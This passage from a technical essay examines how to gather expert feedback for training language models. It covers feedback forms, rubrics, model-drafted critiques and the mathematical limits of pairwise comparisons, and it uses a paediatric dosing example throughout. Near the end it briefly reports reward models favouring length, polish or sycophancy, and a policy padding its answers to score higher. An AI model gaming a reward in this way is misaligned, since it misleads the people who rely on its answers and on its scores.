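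Finally, bits measure how unpredictable a reply is, and an unpredictable reply may be useless. A physician who filled in the form by rolling dice would produce the full 8.2 bits and teach the policy nothing. A single bit that distinguishes 3,000 mg from 300 mg is more useful than a page of detail on punctuation. The calculation can show that a binary label cannot convey the five things, but choosing questions also requires estimating how the trainer would use the replies.

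### Mixing kinds of feedback

Yu, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Diverse AI Feedback For Large Language Model Alignment*, used an information measure to decide which kind of feedback to collect for each prompt. They considered critiques, refinements (rewritten answers) and preferences between two answers. Whatever the kind, they turned it into a pair with a better answer $a^+$ and a worse one $a^-$. For a critique, the better answer was the policy's own revision. They then calculated

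$$IG = H(a^+, a^- \mid q) - H(a^+, a^- \mid q, \pi^*)$$

where $q$ is the prompt. The first term measures how undecided the current policy is between the two answers, based on the probability it gives each. The second measures the same for an ideal policy $\pi^*$, which they estimated with an existing reward model. If the current policy is split 50/50 and the ideal one 95/5, the gain is 1 − 0.29 = 0.71 bits.

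The formula can assign zero gain to the pair from which the policy has most to learn. Suppose the policy gives 95% probability to a dose of 3,000 mg and the ideal policy gives 95% to 300 mg. The policy is as confident in the wrong dose as the ideal policy is in the right one, so the gain is zero.

In a trial on 500 prompts, critiques had a slight edge where the policy was most certain, refinements did best in the middle, and preferences did best where it was least certain. Certainty here meant low perplexity, a measure of how surprising a model finds the words of its own answer. The researchers divided 30,000 prompts into three equal groups by perplexity and assigned one kind of feedback to each. GPT-3.5-turbo, an OpenAI model, supplied all of it, so no human gave any feedback for training. The policy was Vicuna-7B, a small model by today's standards. GPT-4 then scored the trained policies'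 answers from 1 to 5:

| Feedback | Direct preference optimization | Reinforcement learning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Critiques only | 3.68 | 3.58 |
| Refinements only | 3.60 | 3.62 |
| Preferences only | 3.78 | 3.83 |
| One kind per prompt, at random | 3.69 | 3.69 |
| All three for every prompt | 3.59 | 3.56 |
| Matched to uncertainty | 4.16 | 3.96 |

Collecting everything did worst, even though it used three times as much feedback as the matched version. Six language-technology researchers also compared answers to 300 prompts. Among policies trained with direct preference optimization, they preferred the matched policy 51% of the time and the preference-only policy 19% of the time.

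Matching feedback to uncertainty seems to help in this setup, but the particular pairing may not carry over to others. A critique helps only if the policy can act on it, and newer policies revise better than Vicuna did. Yu and colleagues also used the same reward model to choose the pairing and as their main test, which favours their method on that test (though not with the human judges). They reduced every critique to a pair of answers, so the reward model never received the critique's own words, and the experiment measures which kind of feedback produces the most useful pairs.

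*Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (Metz, Geiszl and colleagues, 2025) compared six kinds of feedback in ten reinforcement-learning environments, including simulated walking robots, a robot arm and highway driving. The six were ratings from 1 to 10, comparisons, demonstrations, corrections, descriptions and comparisons of descriptions. A description gave a value to a group of similar situations and actions, roughly like a physician's remark that any answer without the daily limit is poor. Software generated all the feedback from the environments' true rewards and from expert policies, usually 10,000 pieces of each kind.

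The two descriptive kinds of feedback generally did best, though demonstrations did better in the swimming task. Comparisons had no special advantage. When the researchers added noise, the rewards learned from ratings and comparisons became less accurate than those learned from descriptions. Averaging reward models from all six kinds matched the best single kind for one running robot, but was average or worse for a walking one.

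Descriptions worked well, which is encouraging for anyone who would like experts to state rules, but this result depends the most on simulation. The software could average the true rewards over a group of similar cases, which no physician can do, and the researchers acknowledge that such feedback is hard to collect in practice. The simulation also ignored differences in how long each kind of feedback takes, whereas the timings above suggest that a written critique can take three times as long as a comparison. Neither study therefore establishes how to divide an expert's time among the kinds of feedback.

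### What people offer unprompted

Experts might supply some of the five things without a form, simply by writing what they think. Sumers, Ho and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Rewards from Linguistic Feedback*, recorded what people write when they are free to teach as they like. They had 104 pairs of online workers play ten rounds of a game, which gave 1,040 rounds of feedback. In each round, the learner had eight seconds to steer a robot and collect coloured shapes, each worth between −10 and 10 points. Only the teacher knew the values, and after each round the teacher could send the learner any message.

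The researchers sorted the messages with a classifier. Evaluative feedback, such as "good job", appeared in 63% of rounds, descriptive feedback, such as a remark that yellow is bad, in 34%, and imperative feedback, such as "top left would have been better", in 6%. Some rounds had more than one kind. Teachers tended to begin with descriptions and move to plain praise or criticism as the learner improved. When learners did badly in the sixth round, teachers returned to descriptions.

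Descriptive messages were more useful than the most common kind of feedback. The best of three artificial learners reached 58% of the maximum score from descriptive messages alone, 50% from evaluative ones and 32% from imperative ones. If experts behave like these teachers, they will explain less as a policy gets better, and a trainer who gives them only a blank comment box will mostly collect evaluations. To get explanations too, the trainer has to request them on the form.

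The same learner worked partly by treating anything the teacher didn't mention as unimportant. This suited a game with three colours and three shapes, but it would be risky with a physician's comments on a long answer, because a sentence the physician doesn't mention may still contain an error.

### Asking only what could change training

A long form wastes time on questions whose replies the trainer could have guessed. A follow-up question is worth asking if

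$$p \times g > c$$

where $p$ is the chance that the reply changes what the trainer does, $g$ is the average benefit when it does, and $c$ is the cost of the expert's time.

Suppose a question about stakes takes a physician 10 seconds to answer, and physicians have so far rated 99% of misspellings as harmless. If the form fills in "harmless" by default and asks anyway, physicians will change the answer once in 100 times, so each correction will take 1,000 seconds of their time. For wrong doses, the ratings might split evenly among three levels. A default would then be wrong two times in three, and each correction would take 15 seconds.

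Frequency alone isn't enough to decide, though, because the 1% may include a misspelling that turns one drug's name into another's, where $g$ is very large. The form could skip the question for ordinary misspellings and ask it whenever the misspelt word is itself a drug name.

In principle, software could estimate $p$ and $g$ as training proceeds. Metz and colleagues leave this kind of active choice to future work, and Casper and colleagues warn that current methods for picking informative examples rely on estimates of a model's confidence, which can be unreliable. A more modest start is to draw up a fixed set of branches with experts.

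Nobody has tested such a form, but here is how it might handle answer A, which gave the dose as 3,000 mg.

| Question | Physician's reply | When the form asks it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Is the answer acceptable as it stands? | No | Always |
| How sure are you? (four ranges) | Over 98% | Always |
| Highlight the worst error | "3,000 mg" | After "no" |
| What kind of error is it? (six kinds) | Wrong number | After "no" |
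| What should the number be? | 300 mg | After "wrong number" |
| What could happen if a parent acted on it? (three levels) | Serious harm | Unless the category settles it |
| What rule would prevent this error? | Multiply the weight by 15 mg/kg | After "serious harm" |
| Is there another error? | No | After "no" to the first question |

The form never asks whether the dose is too high or too low, or how far out it is, because software can work out both from 3,000 and 300. It skips "What is missing?", which belongs to omissions, and "Does it claim too much or too little?", which belongs to errors of confidence. It also skips "What would settle your doubt?", which it keeps for physicians who are less than 70% sure. The resulting record contains all five things:

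| Field | Record |
| --- | --- |
| Category | Wrong number, in the sentence that gives the dose |
| Magnitude | Ten times too high |
| Direction | Lower it to 300 mg; multiply the weight by 15 mg/kg |
| Stakes | Serious harm |
| Confidence | Over 98% that the answer is unacceptable |

The physician typed one number and one short rule, and clicked for everything else. For answer B, with its misspelt drug name, the physician would only need to select the kind of error and check for others. Showing the physician the calculated magnitude would also catch some slips. Someone who typed 30 instead of 300 would read that the dose was "100 times too high" and might notice the mistake.

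If the form skips some questions, the trainer can't tell whether a blank means that the expert had nothing to report or wasn't asked, so the record should distinguish the two. The skipped questions should still appear in a small random share of reviews, perhaps 1 in 20, because a default that was right for last year's policy may be wrong for this year's.

### Writing a rubric once for many answers

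Every protocol so far requires the expert to read each answer. With rubrics, the expert writes one rubric for each prompt, and a language model uses it to grade the answers. This suits reinforcement learning, where the policy may write many answers to the same prompt. If a rubric took a physician 20 minutes (a made-up figure) and a critique took the 182.5 seconds measured for summaries, writing the rubric would take less time than writing critiques once there were seven answers.

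Writing a rubric also brings out requirements that an expert might overlook when reading an answer. A physician reviewing answer C could easily miss that it lacks a warning about the daily limit, because nothing in the answer mentions one, but would probably put that warning near the top of a list of what a good answer needs. Some criteria can be reused across many prompts. For example, "states the maximum number of doses in 24 hours" would fit most questions about a child's medicine. Points can show how much each criterion matters, as in HealthBench.

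Like a fixed list of error categories, a rubric can miss errors that nobody foresaw. To check for such gaps, the physician can rank about five varied answers by overall quality, and the trainer can compare that ranking with the rubric's. If the rubric ranks "0.3 g" equal to "300 mg" and the physician doesn't, the rubric lacks a criterion for doses that are easy to misread. Experts would need to repeat the check during training, as the policy learns new ways to earn points.

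The grader needs checking too. *Rubric-Based AES with LLM Ensembles* (2026), on the automatic scoring of students' work, reviews evidence of bias in model graders, including one study in which a model gave lower scores on average than people did. It concludes that people still need to validate the grading, though it grants that people are biased too. One approach it describes is to compare a model's labels with human ones and have people redo the labels that fail this check. A physician could do this for a sample of answers, at a small fraction of the cost of grading them all.

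### Letting a model draft the critique

Casper and colleagues cite a 2022 study in which people with no time limit missed more than half of the critical errors in a model's summaries. A language model could read the answer too and list possible errors for the expert to confirm or reject.

OpenAI tested this with CriticGPT, a model trained to criticise computer code. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny et al., 2024) reports that people preferred the model's critiques to human ones in 63% of cases on code with naturally occurring errors. The models also caught more bugs than contractors paid to review code, and found hundreds of errors in ChatGPT training data that people had rated "flawless". The models sometimes invented bugs, but contractors working with a critic caught about as many real bugs as the critic did alone and invented fewer. OpenAI's *Finding GPT-4's mistakes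 with GPT-4* reports that a second reviewer preferred critiques from a person working with CriticGPT to those from an unassisted person more than 60% of the time.

CriticGPT is now history. Stronger models presumably miss fewer errors, but a better draft may also be harder to disagree with. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, tested what suggestions do to the people who review them. They asked 410 crowd workers to label quotes from community conversations by theme, some with a model's suggestions and some without. These are the average times per quote in the main dataset:

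| What the worker saw | Seconds |
| --- | --- |
| No suggestions | 54.3 |
| GPT-4's suggestions as text | 78.0 |
| The same, marked as coming from AI | 78.8 |
| GPT-4's suggestions already highlighted on the form | 66.2 |
| Suggestions from Llama, another model, as text | 91.1 |

Labeling took longer with the suggestions, though part of the increase may come from an extra question about how helpful they were. Workers adopted the suggestions so often that the overall distribution of labels changed significantly. This is an example of anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first plausible answer one sees. The models also scored higher when the researchers tested them against these labels.

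In the main dataset, workers who saw suggestions also reported more confidence in their own answers. A physician's stated confidence could rise too, and the trainer would then give extra weight to verdicts that partly repeat the model's. The workers weren't experts and the themes were a matter of interpretation, so a physician checking a dose may well resist the suggestions better. Because the themes were open to interpretation, the study also can't show how often people accept an error a model invented.

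Experts should be able to avoid much of the anchoring if they judge an answer before seeing the model's draft. In *WhoSaidIt* (2026), a study of labelling in several languages, annotators saw the model's output only after recording their own judgement. The model still caught some examples that they had overlooked. This order saves no reading time, so the reason to use it is to catch more errors. Because experts' time is expensive, it may make sense to show them the draft only for answers where a missed error would be dangerous.

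The critic should also be a different model from the policy. *ACT as Human* (2025), which uses models to label data and check the labels, cites evidence that models favour their own outputs when judging them. Its pipeline also worked better when a second model criticised the labels.

A trainer can measure the remaining risk by planting invented errors in the drafts. If physicians confirm 5 of 50, the acceptance rate is 10%, with a standard error of about 4 percentage points. Comparing each physician's verdicts before and after they see the draft would show how many real errors it helped them find.

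## What a better-or-worse label leaves out

Richer feedback takes up expert time, so a trainer may wonder whether a large number of plain comparisons would do just as well. Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, argue that it wouldn't, at least for magnitude and stakes. Their argument has three premises:

1. Training improves a policy's answers to some prompts at the expense of its answers to others.
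2. Which trade is best depends on how large the errors are and what they would cost.
3. A comparison without noise comes out the same whatever those sizes and costs are.

If all three hold, no method that uses only comparisons can always find the best policy the trainer can reach. Comparisons are ordinal, and the missing information is *cardinal*, meaning that it lets a trainer compare the sizes of differences.

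### Two prompts and two policies

Suppose the trainer can reach only two policies, which differ on two prompts. Policy 1 gives the right dose on the first prompt and misspells "paracetamol" on the second. Policy 2 recommends ten times the right dose on the first prompt and spells the name correctly on the second. Anyone would prefer Policy 1's answer to the first prompt and Policy 2's answer to the second. Now consider two sets of values that agree with those choices:

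| | Value of the right dose | Value of the right spelling | Better policy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First set | 100 | 0.2 | Policy 1 |
| Second set | 0.2 | 100 | Policy 2 |

In Whitfill and Slocum's proof, both sets of values produce exactly the same labels. An algorithm that receives only the labels must therefore return the same policy in both cases, and that policy will be wrong in one of them. Collecting more labels wouldn't help, because they would all repeat the first two.

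The second set of values could make sense, despite looking absurd, if the first prompt came from a quiz and the second from a pharmacy that prints the drug's name on its boxes. The theorem covers every possible set of values, so it doesn't show how often a method would fail on the likely sets.

The proof depends on how much weight each prompt gets. For either prompt alone, the comparison correctly shows the trainer which answer is better, but the trainer doesn't know how much an improvement on one prompt matters relative to an improvement on the other. A physician could provide part of this information without numbers by answering "Which of these two errors would you fix first?" That question is still ordinal, but it compares two improvements instead of two answers to one prompt. The proof therefore rules out less than the paper's title suggests. However, to learn how many misspellings outweigh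 one overdose, the trainer would need many such questions or a number.

Even on a single prompt, a ranking of answers may not show which of two policies is better, because a policy's answers vary. Suppose one policy always tells the parent to ask a pharmacist, while another gives the right dose 99% of the time and a tenfold overdose 1% of the time. The physician ranks the right dose first, the referral second and the overdose last. If the right dose is worth 1, the referral 0 and the overdose −$H$, the first policy averages 0 and the second averages 0.99 − 0.01$H$. The second is better only if $H$ is below 99, and we can't tell from the ranking whether it is.

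### Whether training has to choose

If a trainer could set the answer to each prompt separately, there would be no trade-offs between prompts, and the trainer could use the best answer to each. Similarly, a reward model used to pick the best of several finished answers only has to put them in the right order. It will pick the right one even if its scores greatly exaggerate or understate the differences between them. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) defends comparisons for this reason. *GOPO* (2026) extends the idea to training the policy, using each answer's rank in place of its score on the grounds that learned scores often get the order right and the sizes wrong.

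Training a policy differs from choosing among finished answers because the same parameters produce the answers to every prompt. A change that makes the policy more careful about doses may also make it hedge about history. The penalty for moving away from the starting model adds another trade-off between prompts, because shifting probability on one prompt leaves less room to shift it on the others.

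Whitfill and Slocum looked for such trades by following 100 validation prompts through a run of direct preference optimization (DPO). The average loss fell, but 27% of the prompts ended with a higher loss than they started with.

This is weaker evidence than it appears. At the start of DPO, the policy is identical to the starting model, so every pair has a loss of 0.69. A pair's loss rises above that level exactly when the policy shifts towards the rejected answer relative to the chosen one. A loss above 0.69 on 27% of new pairs therefore means that training moved the policy the right way on the other 73%, which is within the 63% to 77% range of agreement between human annotators. Some of the 27% may have been mislabelled, and the policy may have failed to generalise to the rest. A cleaner test would train a second policy on the losing prompts alone, to see whether it improves on them and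 whether that makes its answers to other prompts worse.

The first premise is still plausible, since no model has the capacity to treat every prompt separately. The dosing and referral examples in earlier sections already support the second by showing how the best choice changes with the downsides of each option. The best replies have addressed the third premise.

### What repeated choices reveal

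Real experts are inconsistent, and their inconsistency contains information. Under the Bradley-Terry model, an expert who picks answer A over answer B with probability $p$ reveals a reward gap of

$$r_A - r_B = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

The gap is 1 if the expert picks A 73% of the time, 2 at 88%, and 4.6 at 99%. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, agree that enough repeated choices by one person would reveal that person's *utilities* (how much each answer is worth to them), apart from an arbitrary zero point. The trainer could then choose the best policy. This is consistent with the two-prompt proof, which assumes the choices contain no noise.

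In *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?*, Aiyer and Shao (2026) worked out how many repeats a trainer needs to rank several models by average utility across many people and tasks. Let $\Delta$ be the smallest difference in average utility between any two models. The obvious method estimates each person's utility gap between two models, limits each estimate to the possible range and averages the results. Limiting the estimates biases the average, so the number of repeats must grow at least as fast as $1/\Delta^2$. Better methods need only about $\log(1/\Delta)$ repeats, and Aiyer and Shao prove that no method can improve on this growth rate.

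One of the better methods is simple enough to do by hand. If a model wins $W$ out of $d$ comparisons with another, the estimated gap (in Bradley-Terry units) is

$$H_W - H_{d-W}, \qquad H_k = 1 + \tfrac12 + \dots + \tfrac1k$$

with $H_0 = 0$. Two wins out of two give 1.5, and one win each gives 0. Here is what the estimate averages over many people who share the same true gap:

| True gap | One comparison each | Two each | Ten each |
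| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2.0 | 0.76 | 1.14 | 1.87 |
| 4.6 | 0.98 | 1.47 | 2.82 |

Ten repeated comparisons nearly recover the smaller gap but fall well short of the larger one. At a gap of 4.6, an expert picks the worse answer only once in 100 times, and the trainer needs those rare mistakes to estimate the gap's size. The size of the most serious errors may therefore take the longest to learn.

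Repeated judgments also have to be independent. A physician who sees the same two answers ten times will remember the earlier choices, so the tenth choice will add little information.

Trainers rarely ask for repeat comparisons of the same answer. Sun and colleagues note that a typical dataset has about half as many comparisons as answers, so each answer appears only once. By contrast, the 130 models on Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard where people vote between two models, had taken part in more than 1.7 million comparisons, an average of over 26,000 per model.

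A reward model can partly make up for this by pooling information across pairs. Its training data never contain the same overdose twice, but they may contain thousands of pairs in which a wrong dose lost to a right one. Sun and colleagues prove that such a model's predicted choice probabilities approach the true ones as the data grow, provided that reward depends smoothly enough on features of the text. Having only one comparison per pair is therefore less of an obstacle than it first appears, though it is still unclear whether the probabilities measure the right thing.

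### A typo and an overdose with the same score

Suppose physicians reject both a misspelling and a tenfold overdose 99% of the time, and click the wrong button the other 1%. Both errors then get the same reward gap of ln 99, or about 4.6. Whitfill and Slocum make this point with a spelling error and dangerous medical advice, which people would both reject nearly every time. No amount of further data would separate the misspelling from the overdose.

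The trouble is that choice frequencies reflect how easily people can tell which answer is better, as well as how much better it is. Let $g$ be the difference that matters and $n$ the amount of noise in that kind of judgement, so that

$$p = \sigma(g/n)$$

The frequencies determine only $g/n$, the ratio of the difference to the noise. A difference of 0.05 with noise of 0.011 gives a frequency of 99%, and so does a difference of 50 with noise of 10.9. The Bradley-Terry model assumes the same noise for every pair, so it counts a visible but trivial error as a large one.

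A grave error can also produce only a small gap. If the overdose is easy to miss in a table of millilitres, hurried physicians might choose the safer answer only 70% of the time. The gap is then 0.85, less than a fifth of the gap for the misspelling.

Zhao, Dai and Awasthi (2025), in *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training*, add that the trainer would have to know in advance how noise depends on strength of preference, which is usually impossible to verify. With some relationships, the strength can't be recovered at all. Suppose the chance of picking an answer is its utility divided by the sum of the two utilities. Utilities of 2 and 1 on one prompt give 67%, and so do utilities of 200 and 100 on another, so even endless comparisons on each prompt wouldn't reveal which prompt mattered more.

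Other signals might help show how strong a preference is. *ResponseRank* (2025) uses the time people take to choose, and estimates preference strength significantly better than a plain Bradley-Terry model. Response time is information beyond the label, though, so this result doesn't show that comparisons alone are enough. Speed may also have the same weakness as frequency, since a physician can reject an obvious typo as quickly as an obvious overdose.

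### How much utility comparisons can lose

The two-prompt proof shows that a trainer may choose the wrong policy, but not how bad the choice could be. *Distortion* measures this as the best achievable average utility divided by the average utility a method reaches by learning from limited feedback. A distortion of 1 means no loss, and 2 means the method reached half of what was possible.

Zhao and colleagues consider the best case for comparisons, in which they are unlimited, free of noise, and available for any answers the trainer chooses. They describe a pretrained model as a set of strategies for answering, and training as learning which strategy to use on which prompt. The model can't tell every prompt apart, so it must treat some alike.

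Their introductory example has three prompts that the model can't distinguish and three strategies. These utilities are one case of it:

| Strategy | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 | Prompt 3 | Total utility | Borda count |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2.0 | 4 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1.0 | 2 |
| C | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 2.7 | 3 |

The Borda count here gives a strategy 2 points for coming first on a prompt and 1 for coming second. Standard RLHF follows this count, as described in the section on calibration, so it chooses A. Strategy C is not the best on any prompt, but it is nearly the best on all of them and has the highest total utility. The distortion is C's total utility divided by A's, or 2.7 / 2 = 1.35.

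A better voting rule wouldn't solve the problem, because all the comparisons would be the same if C's utilities were 0.1 on every prompt, and A would then be the right choice.

Their general theorem is that for any pretrained model with $|S|$ strategies, and any method that learns from comparisons, some set of utilities makes the distortion at least a constant times $\sqrt{|S|}$. Quadrupling the number of strategies doubles this lower bound. The theorem assumes far more possible prompts than strategies or internal categories. It concerns the worst case and does not estimate the loss on ordinary tasks.

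Zhao and colleagues suspect that careful reasoning is a real example of strategy C. A model that backtracks to check its steps wastes time on easy problems and catches mistakes on hard ones. For each of 50 reasoning problems, they took two correct solutions, one with backtracking and one without, and had Google's Gemini 2.0 Pro stand in for the annotator. Gemini preferred the solution without backtracking in a substantial majority of cases.

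Human experts might have chosen differently. The test also used only correct solutions, so it left out cases where checking prevents an error. Still, the mechanism could easily arise in medicine. Suppose that checking every dose against the daily limit makes answers longer and prevents an overdose in one case out of 20. A physician who prefers the shorter answer whenever both are right will choose it 19 times out of 20, although preventing one overdose matters far more than making 19 answers slightly shorter.

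In this theory, a limited amount of cardinal feedback is enough to keep distortion below a constant. Zhao and colleagues cite a voting rule that does this with a number of cardinal questions that grows as $\log^2|S|$. Going from 100 strategies to 10,000 multiplies that number by 4, while the floor on distortion from comparisons alone rises tenfold. The cardinal feedback could be flags on especially poor answers or the strength of a particular preference.

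### When users want different things

In Zhao and colleagues' analysis, distortion arises even if everyone agrees about every answer. Gölz and colleagues study the loss that comes from differences between people. Each user has utilities between 0 and 1 for the possible answers to a prompt, and chooses between two answers according to a personal Bradley-Terry model:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2) = \sigma\big(s\,(u_1 - u_2)\big)$$

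Here $u_1$ and $u_2$ are the user's utilities for the two answers, and $s$ is how sharply choices follow utility. (Gölz and colleagues call it $\beta$, which in earlier formulas was the weight of the penalty for moving away from the starting model.) All users get the same policy. If each supplies one comparison, then even with infinitely many users no method can guarantee a distortion below

$$\frac{s}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-s}}{1-e^{-s}}$$

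The table gives this floor, along with the paper's upper limit for RLHF when the policy is free to move as far as it likes from the starting model:

| Sharpness $s$ | Chance of choosing an answer worth 1 over an answer worth 0 | Floor for any method | Upper limit for RLHF |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 73% | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 2.53 | 6.42 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 5.00 | 25.0 |

Comparisons reveal less about the strength of people's preferences as their choices become more reliable. If choices are noisy, people choose a strongly preferred option more often than a weakly preferred one, so the frequency indicates strength. With less noise, they choose either one nearly every time, and the labels show little more than which option is better, as in the noiseless case.

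A warning about a rare liver condition shows where the floor comes from. Let $s = 5$, and suppose 11.2% of users have the condition. The warning is worth 1 to them, and every other answer is worth 0. For the remaining 88.8%, the warning is worth 0 and every other answer is worth 0.05. Users with the condition nearly always choose the warning, and the rest reject it only 56% of the time, so overall it wins half its comparisons. Every other answer also wins half of its comparisons, so no method can tell from the comparisons which answer contains the warning. Yet the warning's average utility is 0.112, about 2.5 times the 0.044 of any other answer. With many answers to choose from, a method that guesses will almost always miss it.

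Nash learning from human feedback, an alternative to RLHF, looks for a policy whose answers would win at least half the time, on average, against those of any other permitted policy. Gölz and colleagues prove that its distortion never exceeds the floor. In a related model where voters rank the options, *Utilitarian Distortion Under Probabilistic Voting* (2026) improves the limit for the Borda count to about 5.1 at a sharpness of 5 and 10.0 at a sharpness of 10.

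RLHF can do much worse when the policy has to stay near its starting point, and its distortion can grow exponentially in $s$. In the example behind this result, nearly all the comparisons involve an answer that the policy can almost never give. The reward model fits those comparisons well but inaccurately scores the two answers that the policy could choose between.

Oko, Ulichney and colleagues argue in *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* that this blow-up comes from the mismatch and isn't a basic property of RLHF. One of them, Haghtalab, also worked on the original result. They analyse a version of RLHF that caps extreme rewards. If the answers in the comparisons have the same distribution as the starting model's answers, this version's distortion grows only in proportion to $s$, which no method can improve on by more than a constant factor. The paper's lay summary concludes that RLHF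 doesn't usually break down just because users differ. This is a substantial defence of RLHF, though the floor on distortion still applies to every method that uses one comparison per user.

Few studies measure distortion on real preferences. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, used people's ratings of four coffees to simulate one comparison per person, then measured distortion with ratings they had set aside. In the worst-served group, distortion averaged 1.28 under Nash learning and 1.08 under their own method, which can treat groups differently. They also prove that distortion approaches 1 in a group whose members share a favourite answer, if the policy is allowed to give that answer.

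These losses are mild, and they might be similar for a panel of physicians who agree on the right answer. But the worst cases in the theory depend on a few people having far more at stake than everyone else, which is unlikely with coffee because a cup someone dislikes does them little harm.

### Asking what the better answer is worth

*A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment* (2026) repeats the usual practical defence of comparisons, that they are often easier to collect and more reliable than numerical scores. Whitfill and Slocum tried to keep some of that ease by adding one question to each comparison, which asked labelers the most they would pay to get the better answer instead of the worse one. In part of the data, the labelers valued each improvement relative to a reference improvement worth 1.

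Five labelers, a mix of undergraduates and experienced freelancers, gave more than 25,000 such judgements on conversations from Chatbot Arena and an Anthropic dataset. They reported that the extra question made labeling take 6% to 10% longer. The researchers rescaled the amounts so that every labeler's had the same spread.

Their training method, cardinal DPO, replaces the usual loss with

$$\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y' \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y' \mid x)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} - w\right)^2$$

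where $y'$ is the better answer, $y$ is the worse one, $w$ is the stated amount and $\beta$ is again the weight of the penalty for moving. Ordinary DPO tries to widen the margin between the answers in every pair, whereas cardinal DPO tries to make the margin equal to $w$. The margin starts at 0, and the initial push is proportional to $w$. A correction worth $5 therefore pushes 50 times as hard as one worth 10 cents.

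Whitfill and Slocum also prove that a reward model fitted to such amounts for every prompt and pair of answers leads to the best feasible policy. The proof assumes that the amounts are accurate and that a dollar always has the same value to the person stating them.

Their first experiment was small enough to check against people's overall preferences. Two policies differed on only three prompts, and each training method chose a mixture of the two. Cardinal DPO gave more weight to the policy that the labelers preferred overall in 90.27% of 401 cases, and DPO did so in 83.29%. The methods disagreed in only 48 cases, where cardinal DPO was right 91.67% of the time and DPO 33.33%. (A tie counted as a success for both.)

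This result supports the two-prompt argument by showing that real labelers sometimes prefer the policy that comparisons would reject. Comparisons alone were right about five times in six. Whitfill and Slocum had piloted several versions of the experiment and expanded a promising one, which may have exaggerated the difference.

In the second experiment, a reward model, rather than people, supplied exact figures for how much better one response was than another. Cardinal DPO reached a 50% higher average reward than DPO, and did better after 2,000 training steps than DPO did after 14,000. Human labels would be much noisier than the reward model's.

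The third experiment used the human amounts to train a 7-billion-parameter model in the ordinary way. The first five rows show how often each method favoured the answer that the labeler had preferred:

| Measure | DPO | Cardinal DPO |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All pairs | 51.1% | 51.6% |
| Weighted by stated amount | 52.8% | 56.7% |
| Weighted by importance, as rated by Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 46.0% | 49.0% |
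| Pairs that differ in substance | 44.8% | 47.2% |
| Pairs that differ in style | 66.7% | 55.6% |
| Wins against GPT-4 on Arena-Hard | 3.8% | 5.9% |

Cardinal DPO did better on the pairs that mattered more and worse on style, as expected of a method that puts less emphasis on small improvements. But both methods scored close to chance overall, and the results depended heavily on the penalty weight. At a weight of 0.01, cardinal DPO scored 65.0% on all pairs and DPO scored 50.0%. At 0.25, both scored 34.0%, which is below chance. The paper gives no margins of error for these figures. The two style scores match 6 out of 9 and 5 out of 9, so the methods may differ by only one pair, though larger samples could give the same percentages.

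Two other findings that Whitfill and Slocum present as evidence against the Bradley-Terry model are unconvincing. The stated amounts cluster more tightly than a logistic distribution, but Bradley-Terry describes the noise in judgements of a single pair and allows the gaps across 25,000 different pairs to have any distribution. Cardinal DPO also predicted new amounts with 56% less squared error than DPO, but it had trained on amounts and DPO had not, so some advantage was likely even if Bradley-Terry were correct.

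The labels have limits too. Nobody had to pay, so people may have stated amounts they wouldn't really pay. Whitfill and Slocum cite research that found no major difference between stated and paid amounts, but that research didn't concern chatbot answers. Each training item had only one labeler, and on a separate test set the labelers agreed about 67% of the time. In the paper's example of a high amount, the rejected answer was just "#NAME?", which looks like a spreadsheet error and is obviously worse than a real answer. But pricing the difference between 300 mg and 3,000 mg takes medical knowledge, and the study didn't test whether physicians could do it consistently.

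A trainer can use the amount a labeler would pay for an answer to weigh one prompt against another, even though that amount mixes magnitude, stakes and confidence. But a labeler without children might honestly offer very little for a correct paediatric dose, so the trainer should ask what the answer is worth to the person who will rely on it.

### What many comparisons can teach about category and direction

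The two-prompt proof doesn't apply to error category or direction. A single comparison contains neither, but many comparisons together can reveal a good deal about both. Suppose an answer's reward is a weighted sum of its features:

$$r(y) = w_1 f_1(y) + w_2 f_2(y) + \dots$$

where $f_1$ might be 1 if the dose is right and 0 if it is wrong, and $f_2$ might be 1 if the answer has a warning. If the answers vary enough, comparisons reveal which weights are large. A reward model that consistently marks down wrong doses has in effect learned an error category, even if nobody ever named it.

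The reward model can learn the direction of an error in the same way. If 300 mg beats both 330 mg and 270 mg, and 330 mg beats 3,000 mg, it can learn that reward peaks near 300 mg for this child. The trainer could then work out that an answer of 330 mg should be lowered.

This is slower than asking the physician. If an answer failed because of one of 64 equally likely features, identifying which one takes 6 bits of information. At the previous section's estimate of 0.2 to 0.4 bits per comparison, the trainer would need at least 15 to 30 comparisons, even with perfectly chosen pairs, to learn what a physician could record by ticking one box. Pooling comparisons across many prompts reduces the number needed for each prompt, but this helps more with common errors than with rare ones.

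Correlated features cause a problem that is harder to fix. Answers with a warning about the daily limit are usually longer than answers without one. If the two features always occurred together, the comparisons would determine only the sum of their weights, and a reward model could put all the weight on length. The policy could then earn a higher score by padding its answers without including a warning.

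If the features are imperfectly correlated, their effects can still be separated, but this takes more data. In an ordinary linear regression, it takes $1/(1-\rho^2)$ times as much data to estimate the effects of two features with a correlation of $\rho$ as it does for two uncorrelated features at the same precision. That is about 5 times as much at a correlation of 0.9, and 50 times as much at 0.99.

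Such mix-ups occur in practice. Whitfill and Slocum cite several studies in which preference-based measures rewarded length, polished style or sycophancy, sometimes while factual or safety problems went uncorrected. *SEAL* (Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues) proposes ways to measure what a reward model has learned from binary preferences, including a "feature imprint" that shows how strongly particular features affect its scores. A trainer could use such a measure to check whether a reward model rewards the warning or the extra words.

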